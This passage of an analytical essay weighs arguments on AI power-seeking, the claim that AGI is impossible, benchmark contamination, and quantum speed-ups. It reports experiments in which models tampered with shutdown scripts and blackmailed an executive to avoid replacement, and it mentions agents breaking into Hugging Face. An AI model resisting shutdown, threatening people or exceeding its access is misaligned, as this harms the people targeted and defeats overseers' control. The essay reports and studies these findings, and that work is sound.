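The theorem depends on counting states, and the count depends on which states the modeler chooses to include. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the robot's "off" button led to nine such states, Dreamland would contain nine of the twelve places to stay, and the robot would go there three times in four by the same calculation.

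A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but then designers could solve the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. That seems right, but it also undermines the original count. If nine states can matter no more than one, we can infer little about what a machine will do merely from the model having one shutdown state and three rooms.

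A partial reply is that options in the real world are not all copies of each other. Money, for example, can buy food, computers or a trip to Boracay, and most goals distinguish between these. But this reply depends on facts about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to do without.

Thorstad, a philosopher, also denies that a machine's values are like a random draw. If he assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her, swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers train a system towards particular behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but thought it might still be hard to find one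 that gives no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

Training could also lead an agent to value survival and resources for their own sake. Turner's thesis describes this happening to agents that practise a broad range of tasks, because having survival and resources led to better results during training. Thorstad himself mentions a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when placed somewhere with many keys. He thinks language models are less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave moral reasons. That was an informal exchange with an old model, and an agent's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do halfway through a difficult task.

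Even if the theorem did describe real machines, it would fall far short of showing that they would seek world domination. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, Gallow says being a billionaire would help him, but he is not likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor. They add that the exact strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation.

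Gallow also assumed, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random, and worked out mathematically which choices they would favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards having more choices later. He found none towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources as such. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper that Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, casts doubt on the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

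Some of Gallow's results cover only single, isolated decisions, which are a poor test of resource-seeking because people value resources mostly for what they can do with them later. For sequences of decisions, he finds, as Turner does, that random goals favour keeping options open. The two disagree mainly about whether this should be called power. The robot in the corridor, for example, ends up in a room with no power over anyone. Gallow thinks that having more options isn't the same as having power, since a longer menu takes more time to read and having more options than everyone else can cause resentment. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

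Turner came to doubt his own framework. In his thesis, dated May 2022, he predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In an entry dated July 25, 2022, in a list of his mistakes on his website, TurnTrout, he writes that he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems before he realised that trained systems need not seek to maximise their reward. Training uses reward to adjust a program's parameters, strengthening whatever produced good results. The finished program may steer towards something else, or towards nothing very definite. Elsewhere on TurnTrout, he calls the study of optimal policies misleading for thinking about whether AI systems will do what people intend.

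Turner did not abandon the concern, though. His later work with Prasad Tadepalli replaces optimality with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a decision procedure's settings can direct it toward a different result. Turner writes that the new results cover agents that settle for a good enough plan and policies produced by some kinds of training. This answers critics who say that no real machine is optimal. It is a weaker answer to Thorstad, because Turner and Tadepalli still count possible settings, and training does not make all of them equally likely.

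Another reply appeals to the stakes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down opportunities for power if they are smarter than humans and have strange drives. Even a small tendency to seek power could matter a great deal in a machine that had such opportunities. This is a reason to test for the tendency, but it doesn't show whether the tendency exists.

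### What trained models did when people tried to stop them

Researchers looked directly for power-seeking in two groups of experiments in 2025. At Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that the computer would shut down when the model asked for another problem. The model could comply or tamper with the file that carried out the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the file in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still tampered with the file in 7 of 100.

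Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems but also warned that a shutdown would prevent them from doing so, without clear instructions about which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped interfering. On this reading, o3 interfered with the shutdown because it was trying to finish its assigned task.

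The Palisade researchers then tested more models, and some interfered with the shutdown script despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97% of runs. Confusion about priorities therefore does not fully explain the behavior. But the test was small and artificial, and much of the interference came from a tendency to finish the task, which does not require a general wish to survive.

In an Anthropic experiment, researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, with access to its email. In one version, the model read that an executive planned to replace it with a model whose goals differed from its own, and found embarrassing private information about him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used this information to threaten the executive in 96% of runs, and several competitors did so in roughly 80% or more. The models made no such threats in a control version with no planned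 replacement and no conflict of goals. Telling them not to misuse personal information reduced the threats but did not eliminate them.

A sceptic could say that the researchers' scenario steered the models towards making threats. The researchers put the secret in the model's inbox, removed most of the harmless ways to object, and tested systems that had learned from vast amounts of fiction in which threatened computers fight back. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said that it knew of no such case in ordinary use. The rates measure how models behave in a contrived situation, not how often they will face one. They still count against Smith's reassurance, because an actual executive would have faced a real threat even if the model had no will.

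The models in both experiments are now old, but the newer agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also seem to have treated access as a means to something else.

This behaviour depended on instructions and training, not on operations per second. In Palisade's test, one added instruction reduced o3's rate from 79 in 100 to 7 in 100 without any change to the model, and a faster chip would only have given the same answers sooner. Training also matters, since different models behaved differently under the same instructions. More computing power can contribute indirectly by helping developers train more capable models, and Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to recognise more ways to achieve its goals. But the weather service could make its computer a million times faster and still switch it off without resistance, because the forecasting program cannot treat being switched off as an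 obstacle to anything.

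## Do the limits of mathematics prevent machines from matching human intelligence?

A machine that seeks power is dangerous only if it is capable of gaining it. Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, deny that machines can have a will. They also deny that any machine will ever match the general intelligence of a human being. Their case is among the most detailed defences of the conclusion that no computing machine could ever dominate. *Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on Astral Codex Ten, chose their book after a search for the best technical book against the idea of a world-ending AI.

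### An argument about models

Many AI researchers hope to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that copes with the problems of the human world at least as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022, argue that nobody ever will. They rule out even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. In shortened form, the argument is:

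1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No such model is possible for a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
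6. So an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, so better data, hardware or software would make no difference. They put it in the same class as a problem from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A faster computer does not change that result. The revised and expanded second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), kept the core argument.

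In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith restated their argument to answer newer objections. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), they write that it is "not a claim about computational speed or hardware" but about the availability of models. An algorithm carries out a model, and a computer a million times faster would only carry out an inadequate model a million times faster. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of how many operations per second match a brain therefore do not affect the argument.

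Computing power could still matter indirectly. Training an AI model is a search for a good set of parameters, and a faster machine can search further. Landgrebe and Smith have to show that this search will fail however long it runs, and they rely on their account of complex systems to do so.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith's book gives for a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once. It draws on a supply of energy, so it does not settle into balance, and its relation to its surroundings keeps changing. Small differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages are a poor guide to what it will do. The weather, the stock market and the brain are standard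 examples. An airliner is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers have equations that predict how it flies.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, spotted a problem with this. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes a passage in which the book describes complex systems as those that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. If "complex" means that, step 4 is true almost by definition. But step 5 then needs much more support, because it assumes that nobody can model the brain well enough, which is the point in dispute.

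### A gamble that makes the average player rich

Landgrebe and Smith treat non-ergodicity as the formal core of their case. Take some quantity $X$ that changes over time, such as a person's wealth. There are two ways to average it. One is to follow a single person for a very long time. The other is to look at a very large number of people at one moment, which gives the ensemble average, written $E[X]$. The process is ergodic if both give the same answer:

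$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

It is non-ergodic if the long-run average on the left does not exist, or if it differs from $E[X]$ for more than a negligible share of possible histories.

They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with, say, $100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor per round is

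$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

a gain of 5%. But a player who gets as many heads as tails multiplies by 1.5 and by 0.6 equally often, so the growth factor per round for that player is

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} = \sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949,$$

a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, but three out of four players have lost money. The gap between the average and the typical result widens as the game goes on.

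| Rounds | Average over all players | Typical (median) player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones hold nearly all the money. Anyone who looked only at the average would recommend the game, even though it ruins most players.

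The gamble shows that careless averaging can mislead, but it is also very easy to model, since two numbers and a coin were enough to fill in the whole table. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regularity. They may be right, but their case then depends on irregularity, and a process can be non-ergodic by their own definition without being irregular.

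### From the gamble to machine learning

To apply the idea to AI, they turn to the way developers train models. A developer collects $n$ examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct output $y_i$, and adjusts the model $f$ to make its average error on them small:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong each output is. The developer wants a small error on future cases, where the error is the average of $\ell$ over the distribution those cases come from. Statistical theory relates this error to the error on the examples, provided that the future cases and the examples come from the same distribution.

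In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue that a system with low error on its training data may still perform badly later, because the world and the people in it constantly produce situations that the data do not contain. Their example is a spam filter, which developers train on emails that people have already sorted. If spammers then change their wording, the filter receives messages unlike those it learned from and makes mistakes.

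That much is true, and developers know it well, but "no guarantee" is a much weaker claim than "impossible". A doctor who has treated a thousand patients has no guarantee about the next one, but is still worth consulting. To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that new situations never resemble old ones closely enough for learning to help.

Non-ergodicity does not show this either, because it is not the same as a changing distribution. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the other lands heads one time in ten. Across many such people, half the tosses are heads, but any one person sees either 90% or 10% heads in the long run, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after a dozen tosses, the person can almost certainly tell from the past results which coin it is, and can then predict the next toss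 correctly about nine times in ten.

People, too, can learn only from the past of a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. But naming the ability does not explain why brains can have it and computers cannot, and an explanation is needed because they also insist that the brain is a physical thing that obeys physical laws.

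The philosopher Jonathan Simon contends that the argument from coping fails under either of two meanings of coping with events such as hurricanes and stock-market crashes. If coping means acting as well as someone with an adequate model of the event would, then people do not cope either, and the best help they have comes from imperfect computer models. If coping means getting by on rough and often mistaken guesses, then it does not require an adequate model, and a machine might get by on rough guesses as well.

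### Could a large network or a quantum computer copy the brain?

Some defenders of AGI think a mathematical result, the universal approximation theorem, supports their position. George Cybenko proved it for one kind of neural network, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved it for others. According to the theorem, a network with a single layer of hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a closed and bounded range of inputs, if it has enough units.

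In the simplest case, where the input is one number, a hidden unit can act as a switch that turns on at a chosen point. Adding a second switch that cancels the first at a slightly higher input produces a block of output. Enough narrow blocks of the right heights, side by side, can approximate any continuous curve, as a bar chart can. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what that person does, some network could imitate it.

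Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem gives no method for finding the right parameters. This is correct and a good reply to people who treat the theorem as a guarantee. They add that it covers only fixed functions over a bounded range, while the world keeps changing and there may be no stable function to imitate.

This second complaint is weaker than it looks, because a fixed function can still respond to change if the changes are part of its input. A chess program follows a fixed rule, yet it plays sensibly in positions nobody has seen before. Whether anyone can find such a rule for life outside chess is an open question, which the theorem was not meant to settle.

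Other defenders start from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a computer can calculate whatever a person could calculate by mechanically following rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about nature, the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer cannot do this in his strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so it seems that a quantum computer could, in principle, do whatever a brain does.

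Landgrebe and Smith give three replies, including that the principle is a conjecture rather than a proven theorem, and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or highly idealised settings. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, who had raised the principle against the book three years earlier, also treated the matter as open. Pointing out that the principle is unproven removes one argument that AGI is possible, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible, because the principle may still be true.

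Their next reply is practical and much more convincing. Simulating a brain in this way would require its Hamiltonian (the expression for its energy, from which physicists calculate how it will change) and the starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and of everything around them that affects them. Nobody can measure all that, and a quantum computer would not supply the measurements. Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives this reply some support. The reviewer noted in 2023 that scientists had mapped all the connections between the worm's 302 neurons and still could not model its behaviour.

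Finally, they object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path through a non-ergodic world, and would not provide a model that predicts that world. But the brain has no such model either, and people cope without one. By the book's definition, an AGI only has to cope about as well as a human being. If the simulation had senses and a body and acted just as the original person would have, it would meet that standard without predicting the world any better than the person did.

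### No known method, or no possible one?

The replies to Deutsch's principle show a pattern that Rapaport found throughout the book. He noted that "cannot" might mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. He argued that Landgrebe and Smith claim the second but support it mostly with evidence for the first, in phrases such as "any existing form of mathematics". Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, but the book offers no comparable argument about the brain.

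Landgrebe and Smith say that modelling complex systems would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus. They appeal to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say concluded that such an advance would never come. The physicists' opinion deserves some weight, but Rapaport replied that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

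He also thought they set the standard too high by expecting a machine to have a perfect model, since no person has one. People drive cars, talk and run businesses with a very partial understanding of what is going on, and sometimes they get it badly wrong. A balloonist does not need to follow every atom in the balloon, and most of that information would be a distraction.

This is a little unfair to Landgrebe and Smith. As Simon explains their terms, an "adequate" model only has to predict accurately enough for the task at hand. But by that standard the dispute is no longer purely mathematical, because someone has to find out how much accuracy each task needs and how much a machine can achieve. Nobody has an exact general solution for the motion of even three bodies under gravity, yet two NASA asteroid missions that Simon mentions, DART and OSIRIS-REx, succeeded because good approximations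 were enough. Landgrebe and Smith themselves call a weather forecast a partial emulation of the weather, and people plan harvests around forecasts.

Step 2 of the argument, that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the brain, is probably the weakest. Simon distinguishes a copy of a particular thing from a new thing of the same kind. Predicting where a hurricane now at sea will make landfall requires a detailed model of that hurricane, but creating a realistic artificial hurricane does not. Similarly, a person who hopes to live on inside a computer may need an extremely faithful copy of their own brain, whereas an AGI would only have to be a system with human-level intelligence. Much of what the brain does, such as keeping the heart beating, might not be necessary for that.

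Rapaport compares the book's argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon. Such a proof would be a good argument against using ladders, but people reached the moon by rocket. His reply shows only that there might be other ways to build an AGI, not that any of them would work.

### Conversation and benchmarks

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier version of the argument that was specific enough to check. They argued that an AGI would have to master human dialogue, that no mathematical model of dialogue is possible, and that AGI is therefore impossible. They thought that nobody could ever collect enough data, because conversation varies as much as human culture does, and that words alone leave out too much of what speakers mean. In their judgement, work since the 1960s, from the ELIZA program to Siri and Alexa, had produced nothing close to a machine that could hold a conversation.

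Language models can now talk at length about almost anything, and Luna, the agent with the shop in San Francisco, interviewed job applicants by telephone. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that no machine has mastered dialogue in full generality. Their 2026 paper classes language models as partial models of a complex system and gives mostly correct syntax as an example of what such models capture. But conducting an interview takes more than syntax. Landgrebe and Smith underestimated how far training on text could go, which is a reason to be cautious about their confidence that it can go no further.

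In the same paper, they try to explain away AI models' high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects written in Python. A model solves a problem if its repaired code passes the project's own automated tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, the best reported scores were near 80%.

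In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), including tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some official solutions from memory, presumably because the problems and answers were public and had ended up in the training data.

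Memorised answers raise a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The figure of 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems for the audit that the model kept failing. The audit is a good reason to distrust the score, but only the memorised answers suggest that the models were less capable than they seemed.

Landgrebe and Smith also compare this score with SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark whose designers tried to keep its problems out of the training data. Leading models solved about 23% of its problems when it appeared in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that some of the gap arose because the new tasks were longer and harder, and that the comparison cannot show how much. If the precautions worked, a model that could only repeat what it had already seen should have scored close to zero.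 The launch score also measures only the models of 2025, while a mathematical limit would have to hold for all later models.

Other tests have similar problems. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no consistently reliable way to detect such prior exposure. Developers also have a motive to tune their models to well-known tests, which usually makes those tests poor measures of ability.

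Landgrebe and Smith write that a broken test shows neither that an ability is present nor that it is missing. They accept that models keep making measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist leaks, and that programmers get good results from language models if they carefully review the output. They nevertheless predict that fresh problems, withheld from training and continually replaced, will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training material. This prediction fits poorly with the progress they acknowledge, and they don't name a score that would refute it.

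### Power without general intelligence

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right and nobody ever builds an AGI, the claim in their book's title, that machines will never rule the world, also depends on the premise that only an AGI could rule it. They come closest to supplying that premise in their argument against the singularity that Kurzweil predicted. They write that, to reach the singularity, a machine would at first need people's help with highly complex goals. It would therefore have to persuade people to help, which they say only an AGI could do.

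This might rule out one story about a machine that rises from nothing, but it does not cover a government that hands its missiles to a computer, as in *Colossus*, or people who willingly supply whatever abilities the machine lacks. Landgrebe and Smith accept that narrow programs can beat any human at particular tasks, such as Go. NCOR Wiki's *WhyMachines* lists Ragnar Fjelland's paper "Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world" among responses to the book. Rapaport remarked that a machine that failed to understand a pun could still rule the world.

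Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thought that machines might, in a sense, already rule the world. Unthinking algorithms choose much of what people see on social media, and software that few people understand handles more and more of human business. The reviewer quoted Winston Churchill's 1925 complaint that newspapers did an immense amount of thinking for the average person. But this kind of influence falls far short of world domination. Newspapers and social media companies have owners with their own interests, and governments can regulate both.

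The same reviewer suggested that the book's arguments might have an unintended implication for safety. People often build things they do not fully understand, and if nobody can predict a complex system, nobody can formally guarantee that a sufficiently complex machine will be safe. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a computer is not a complex system in their sense, because it only carries out fixed operations. Simon doubts this because a neural network's parameters keep changing during training, the network can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the rest, and small differences may lead to quite different results. OpenAI's agents also ran on fixed arithmetic, yet the company did not foresee that they would attack Hugging Face.

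## What does a quantum computer add to computing power?

The common reply is that a quantum computer also performs only mathematical operations, though different ones. The physicist Michio Kaku thinks the difference is enormous. *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he illustrates it with a mouse in a maze. In his comparison, a digital computer has to work out the mouse's path at every junction, which "takes forever", while a quantum computer "instantly analyzes all possible trajectories simultaneously".

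Measuring a quantum computer gives only a single random outcome, and the difficult part of quantum computing is making that outcome useful. Aaronson's *Book Review*, which is scathing about Kaku's book *Quantum Supremacy*, rejects the idea that a quantum computer could pick the best of any number of plans at once, calling it the "Misconception of Misconceptions". If Kaku were right, a machine seeking power would hardly have to search for a way to get it.

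### Amplitudes that cancel

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Physicists write its state as

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1.$$

If neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. A measurement gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. It also leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so nobody can then read the original amplitudes.

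Unlike the probabilities that describe a coin hidden under a cup, amplitudes can be negative. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aaronson remarked that nobody would ever talk about a negative 30% chance of rain. The Hadamard transform, a common quantum operation, can produce a negative amplitude. It turns 0 into a superposition with amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$ for each value, and it turns 1 into the same superposition except that the amplitude for 1 is $-1/\sqrt{2}$.

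Suppose a qubit starts at 0. After one Hadamard transform, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two transforms without a measurement in between, there are two paths to the result 1, and their amplitudes cancel:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.$$

The amplitudes of the two paths to 0 add up to 1, so the qubit always returns to 0. If somebody measures it between the transforms, only one path remains, and the result is 1 half the time. Aaronson points out in *The surprising consequence is that amplitudes can interfere* that removing a path can make an outcome more likely. This cancelling and reinforcing of amplitudes is called interference, and it doesn't happen with coins.

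A group of $n$ qubits has $2^n$ amplitudes, one for each string of $n$ zeros and ones. A quantum computer can easily put every possible answer to a problem into superposition, but measuring it then gives only a random answer, which is no better than guessing. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, even though nobody knows beforehand which answers are right. Researchers have found ways to do this for some kinds of problem but not for most.

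Kaku's book also claims that quantum computers can solve problems that digital computers could not solve even with infinite time. Aaronson replies that an ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, given exponentially more time, because it can keep track of all the amplitudes. For 50 qubits, there are about a quadrillion amplitudes, which take up 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each, and every extra qubit doubles the amount. This soon becomes infeasible in practice, but the problems remain computable in principle because the limit is only on efficiency.

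### Where the large speed-ups are

Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* lists the main known uses of quantum computers: simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of the encryption now in use, and eventually bringing modest benefits in optimization, machine learning and other areas. He says the list has hardly changed, in broad outline, in a quarter of a century.

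A quantum computer would break codes using Shor's algorithm, which finds the prime factors of a large number. The algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding how often a certain sequence repeats, and interference suppresses most results that don't fit the repetition. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. The evidence that they can't, as Spiropulu and Neven say, is about fifty years of failed attempts to find a way.

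Simulation is the more natural use. Describing a group of interacting electrons takes a number of amplitudes that grows exponentially with the size of the group, and a quantum computer can represent them with its own amplitudes. Spiropulu and Neven give the example of a fast particle slowing down in the hot, dense fuel of a fusion reactor. Laboratory experiments under such conditions last billionths of a second or less, so a simulation could supply data that are almost impossible to measure.

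Aaronson says it is at least plausible that quantum computers would speed up progress in biochemistry and superconductors, but far from guaranteed, because they have to beat the best classical methods for the same problems. One of his readers added that industrial chemists mostly want static properties, such as a molecule's lowest energy, whereas the clear exponential advantage of quantum computers is in calculating how a system changes over time.

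### How long would it take to search for a key?

Search comes closest to Kaku's picture because it applies to almost any problem whose answers can be checked. Suppose exactly one of $N$ keys opens a file, and the only way to learn whether a key works is to test it. An ordinary computer needs about $N/2$ tests on average. Lov Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, needs about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N}$.

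Suppose there are four keys. The computer starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each key. It runs the test on the whole superposition and reverses the sign of the amplitude for the key that passes. If that is the third key, the amplitudes become 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2, and their average is 1/4. The computer then reflects each amplitude about this average, replacing an amplitude $a$ with $2 \times \frac{1}{4} - a$. The results are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so a measurement is certain to give the third key after a single test.

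When there are many more keys, each round shifts only a little amplitude to the right one. Zalka (2008), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, gives the chance of success after $T$ rounds, which one can write as

$$p_T = \sin^2\big((2T+1)\theta\big), \qquad \sin\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For a million keys, the formula gives these values:

| Tests | Chance of success, Grover | Chance of success, ordinary search |
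| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4% | 0.01% |
| 393 | 50% | 0.04% |
| 785 | nearly 100% | 0.08% |
| 1,570 | nearly 0% | 0.16% |

The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. Rounds after the 785th move amplitude away from the right key, so the user has to know when to stop. A machine that really tested every key at once would finish after one test.

A modern encryption key often has 128 bits, which gives $2^{128}$ possibilities. Grover's algorithm would need

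$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{2^{128}} \approx 0.785 \times 2^{64} \approx 1.45 \times 10^{19}$$

rounds. At one microsecond each, they would take roughly 460,000 years. A microsecond is optimistic, since each round has to run the cipher on the superposition and then undo its intermediate results. Zalka notes that stopping early, at the risk of having to start again, cuts the average number of rounds by about 12%, which still leaves some 400,000 years.

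Using $S$ quantum computers speeds up the search only by a factor of about $\sqrt{S}$. The rounds have to run one after another, because each works on the amplitudes that the previous one produced. If the machines divide the keys among themselves, each has $N/S$ keys to search and needs about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N/S}$ rounds. A million machines would therefore finish only a thousand times sooner, after about 460 years. Finishing within a year would take around 210 billion machines. Zalka proves that no other arrangement does better, even one in which the machines share a superposition.

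### Could somebody find a better algorithm?

For this kind of search, no. The proof compares two runs of the same algorithm, one in which key $y$ opens the file and another in which no key does. Both runs start in the same state, $\phi_0$. A test can drive them apart only to the extent that the computer has put amplitude on $y$, and the probabilities it spreads over all the keys can't add up to more than 1. Writing $\phi_T^y$ and $\phi_T$ for the two states after $T$ tests, Zalka adds up the squared distance between them for every possible $y$ and shows that

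$$\sum_y \big|\phi_T^y - \phi_T\big|^2 \le 4T^2.$$

An algorithm can identify the right key with certainty only if this sum reaches about $2N$, which requires at least $\sqrt{N/2}$ tests, or about $0.71\sqrt{N}$. Grover's algorithm uses $0.785\sqrt{N}$, and Zalka tightens the same argument to raise the minimum to that number.

Researchers can still get a faster search by using partial search, which finds only the part of the list that contains the right item. This is similar to finding only the first few digits of a key. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) covers a method of this kind, but reports that a straightforward way of running it in parallel does not beat existing parallel versions of Grover's algorithm.

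The proof covers only searches in which testing possible answers is the sole source of information. A problem with more structure might allow a larger speed-up, as factoring does, so Grover's limit does not settle how quantum computers would handle NP-complete problems, which include many questions about timetables, routes and packing. A proposed answer to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds answers efficiently in every case. An efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for all of them.

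Most experts suspect that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently either, though nobody has proved it. Grover's algorithm alone would still take exponential time. A puzzle with 200 yes-or-no choices has $2^{200}$ possible answers, and Grover's algorithm would need about $10^{30}$ rounds, or some 30 quadrillion years at a microsecond each. Ordinary programs often do well on real timetables because these have patterns that a blind search doesn't use.

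The same arithmetic applies to a machine that plans ahead. If it has 30 options at every step, there are about $6 \times 10^{14}$ plans of ten steps. A quadratic speed-up would at best let it search through plans of 20 steps with a similar number of tests. Planning twice as far ahead would be useful, but it is far from examining every possible path. Even this comparison overstates the quantum computer's advantage, because its steps are slower and a good chess program doesn't examine most of the possible continuations.

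### Does superintelligence need impossible computations?

Grabowska and Gunia argued in 2024 that quantum computers do not lead to superintelligence. They start from the expectation, shared by Good and Kurzweil, that superintelligence will come from growing computing power. They think that to bring about an intelligence explosion, quantum computers would apparently have to cross two barriers that limit ordinary ones. The first separates computable problems from uncomputable ones, such as Turing's halting problem. Crossing it would be hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no ordinary computer could compute in any amount of time. The second separates problems that computers can solve efficiently from those that take exponential time.

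They find that quantum computers generally cross neither barrier, though they offer exponential speed-ups in special cases. That is mostly right. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one given enough time, so a problem that is uncomputable for an ordinary computer is also uncomputable for a quantum one. Schemes for hypercomputation usually need something infinite, such as infinitely precise measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time, which known physics doesn't seem to provide.

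The conclusion follows only if superintelligence requires crossing these barriers, and there is little reason to think it does. People have no general method for the halting problem and don't solve large NP-complete problems efficiently, so a system could presumably be much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion without these abilities either. Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on something no algorithm can reproduce, but Grabowska and Gunia say that nobody has shown that quantum effects produce the mind. They also correctly observe that nobody has proved general reasoning to be computable, but this is only a reason for doubt.

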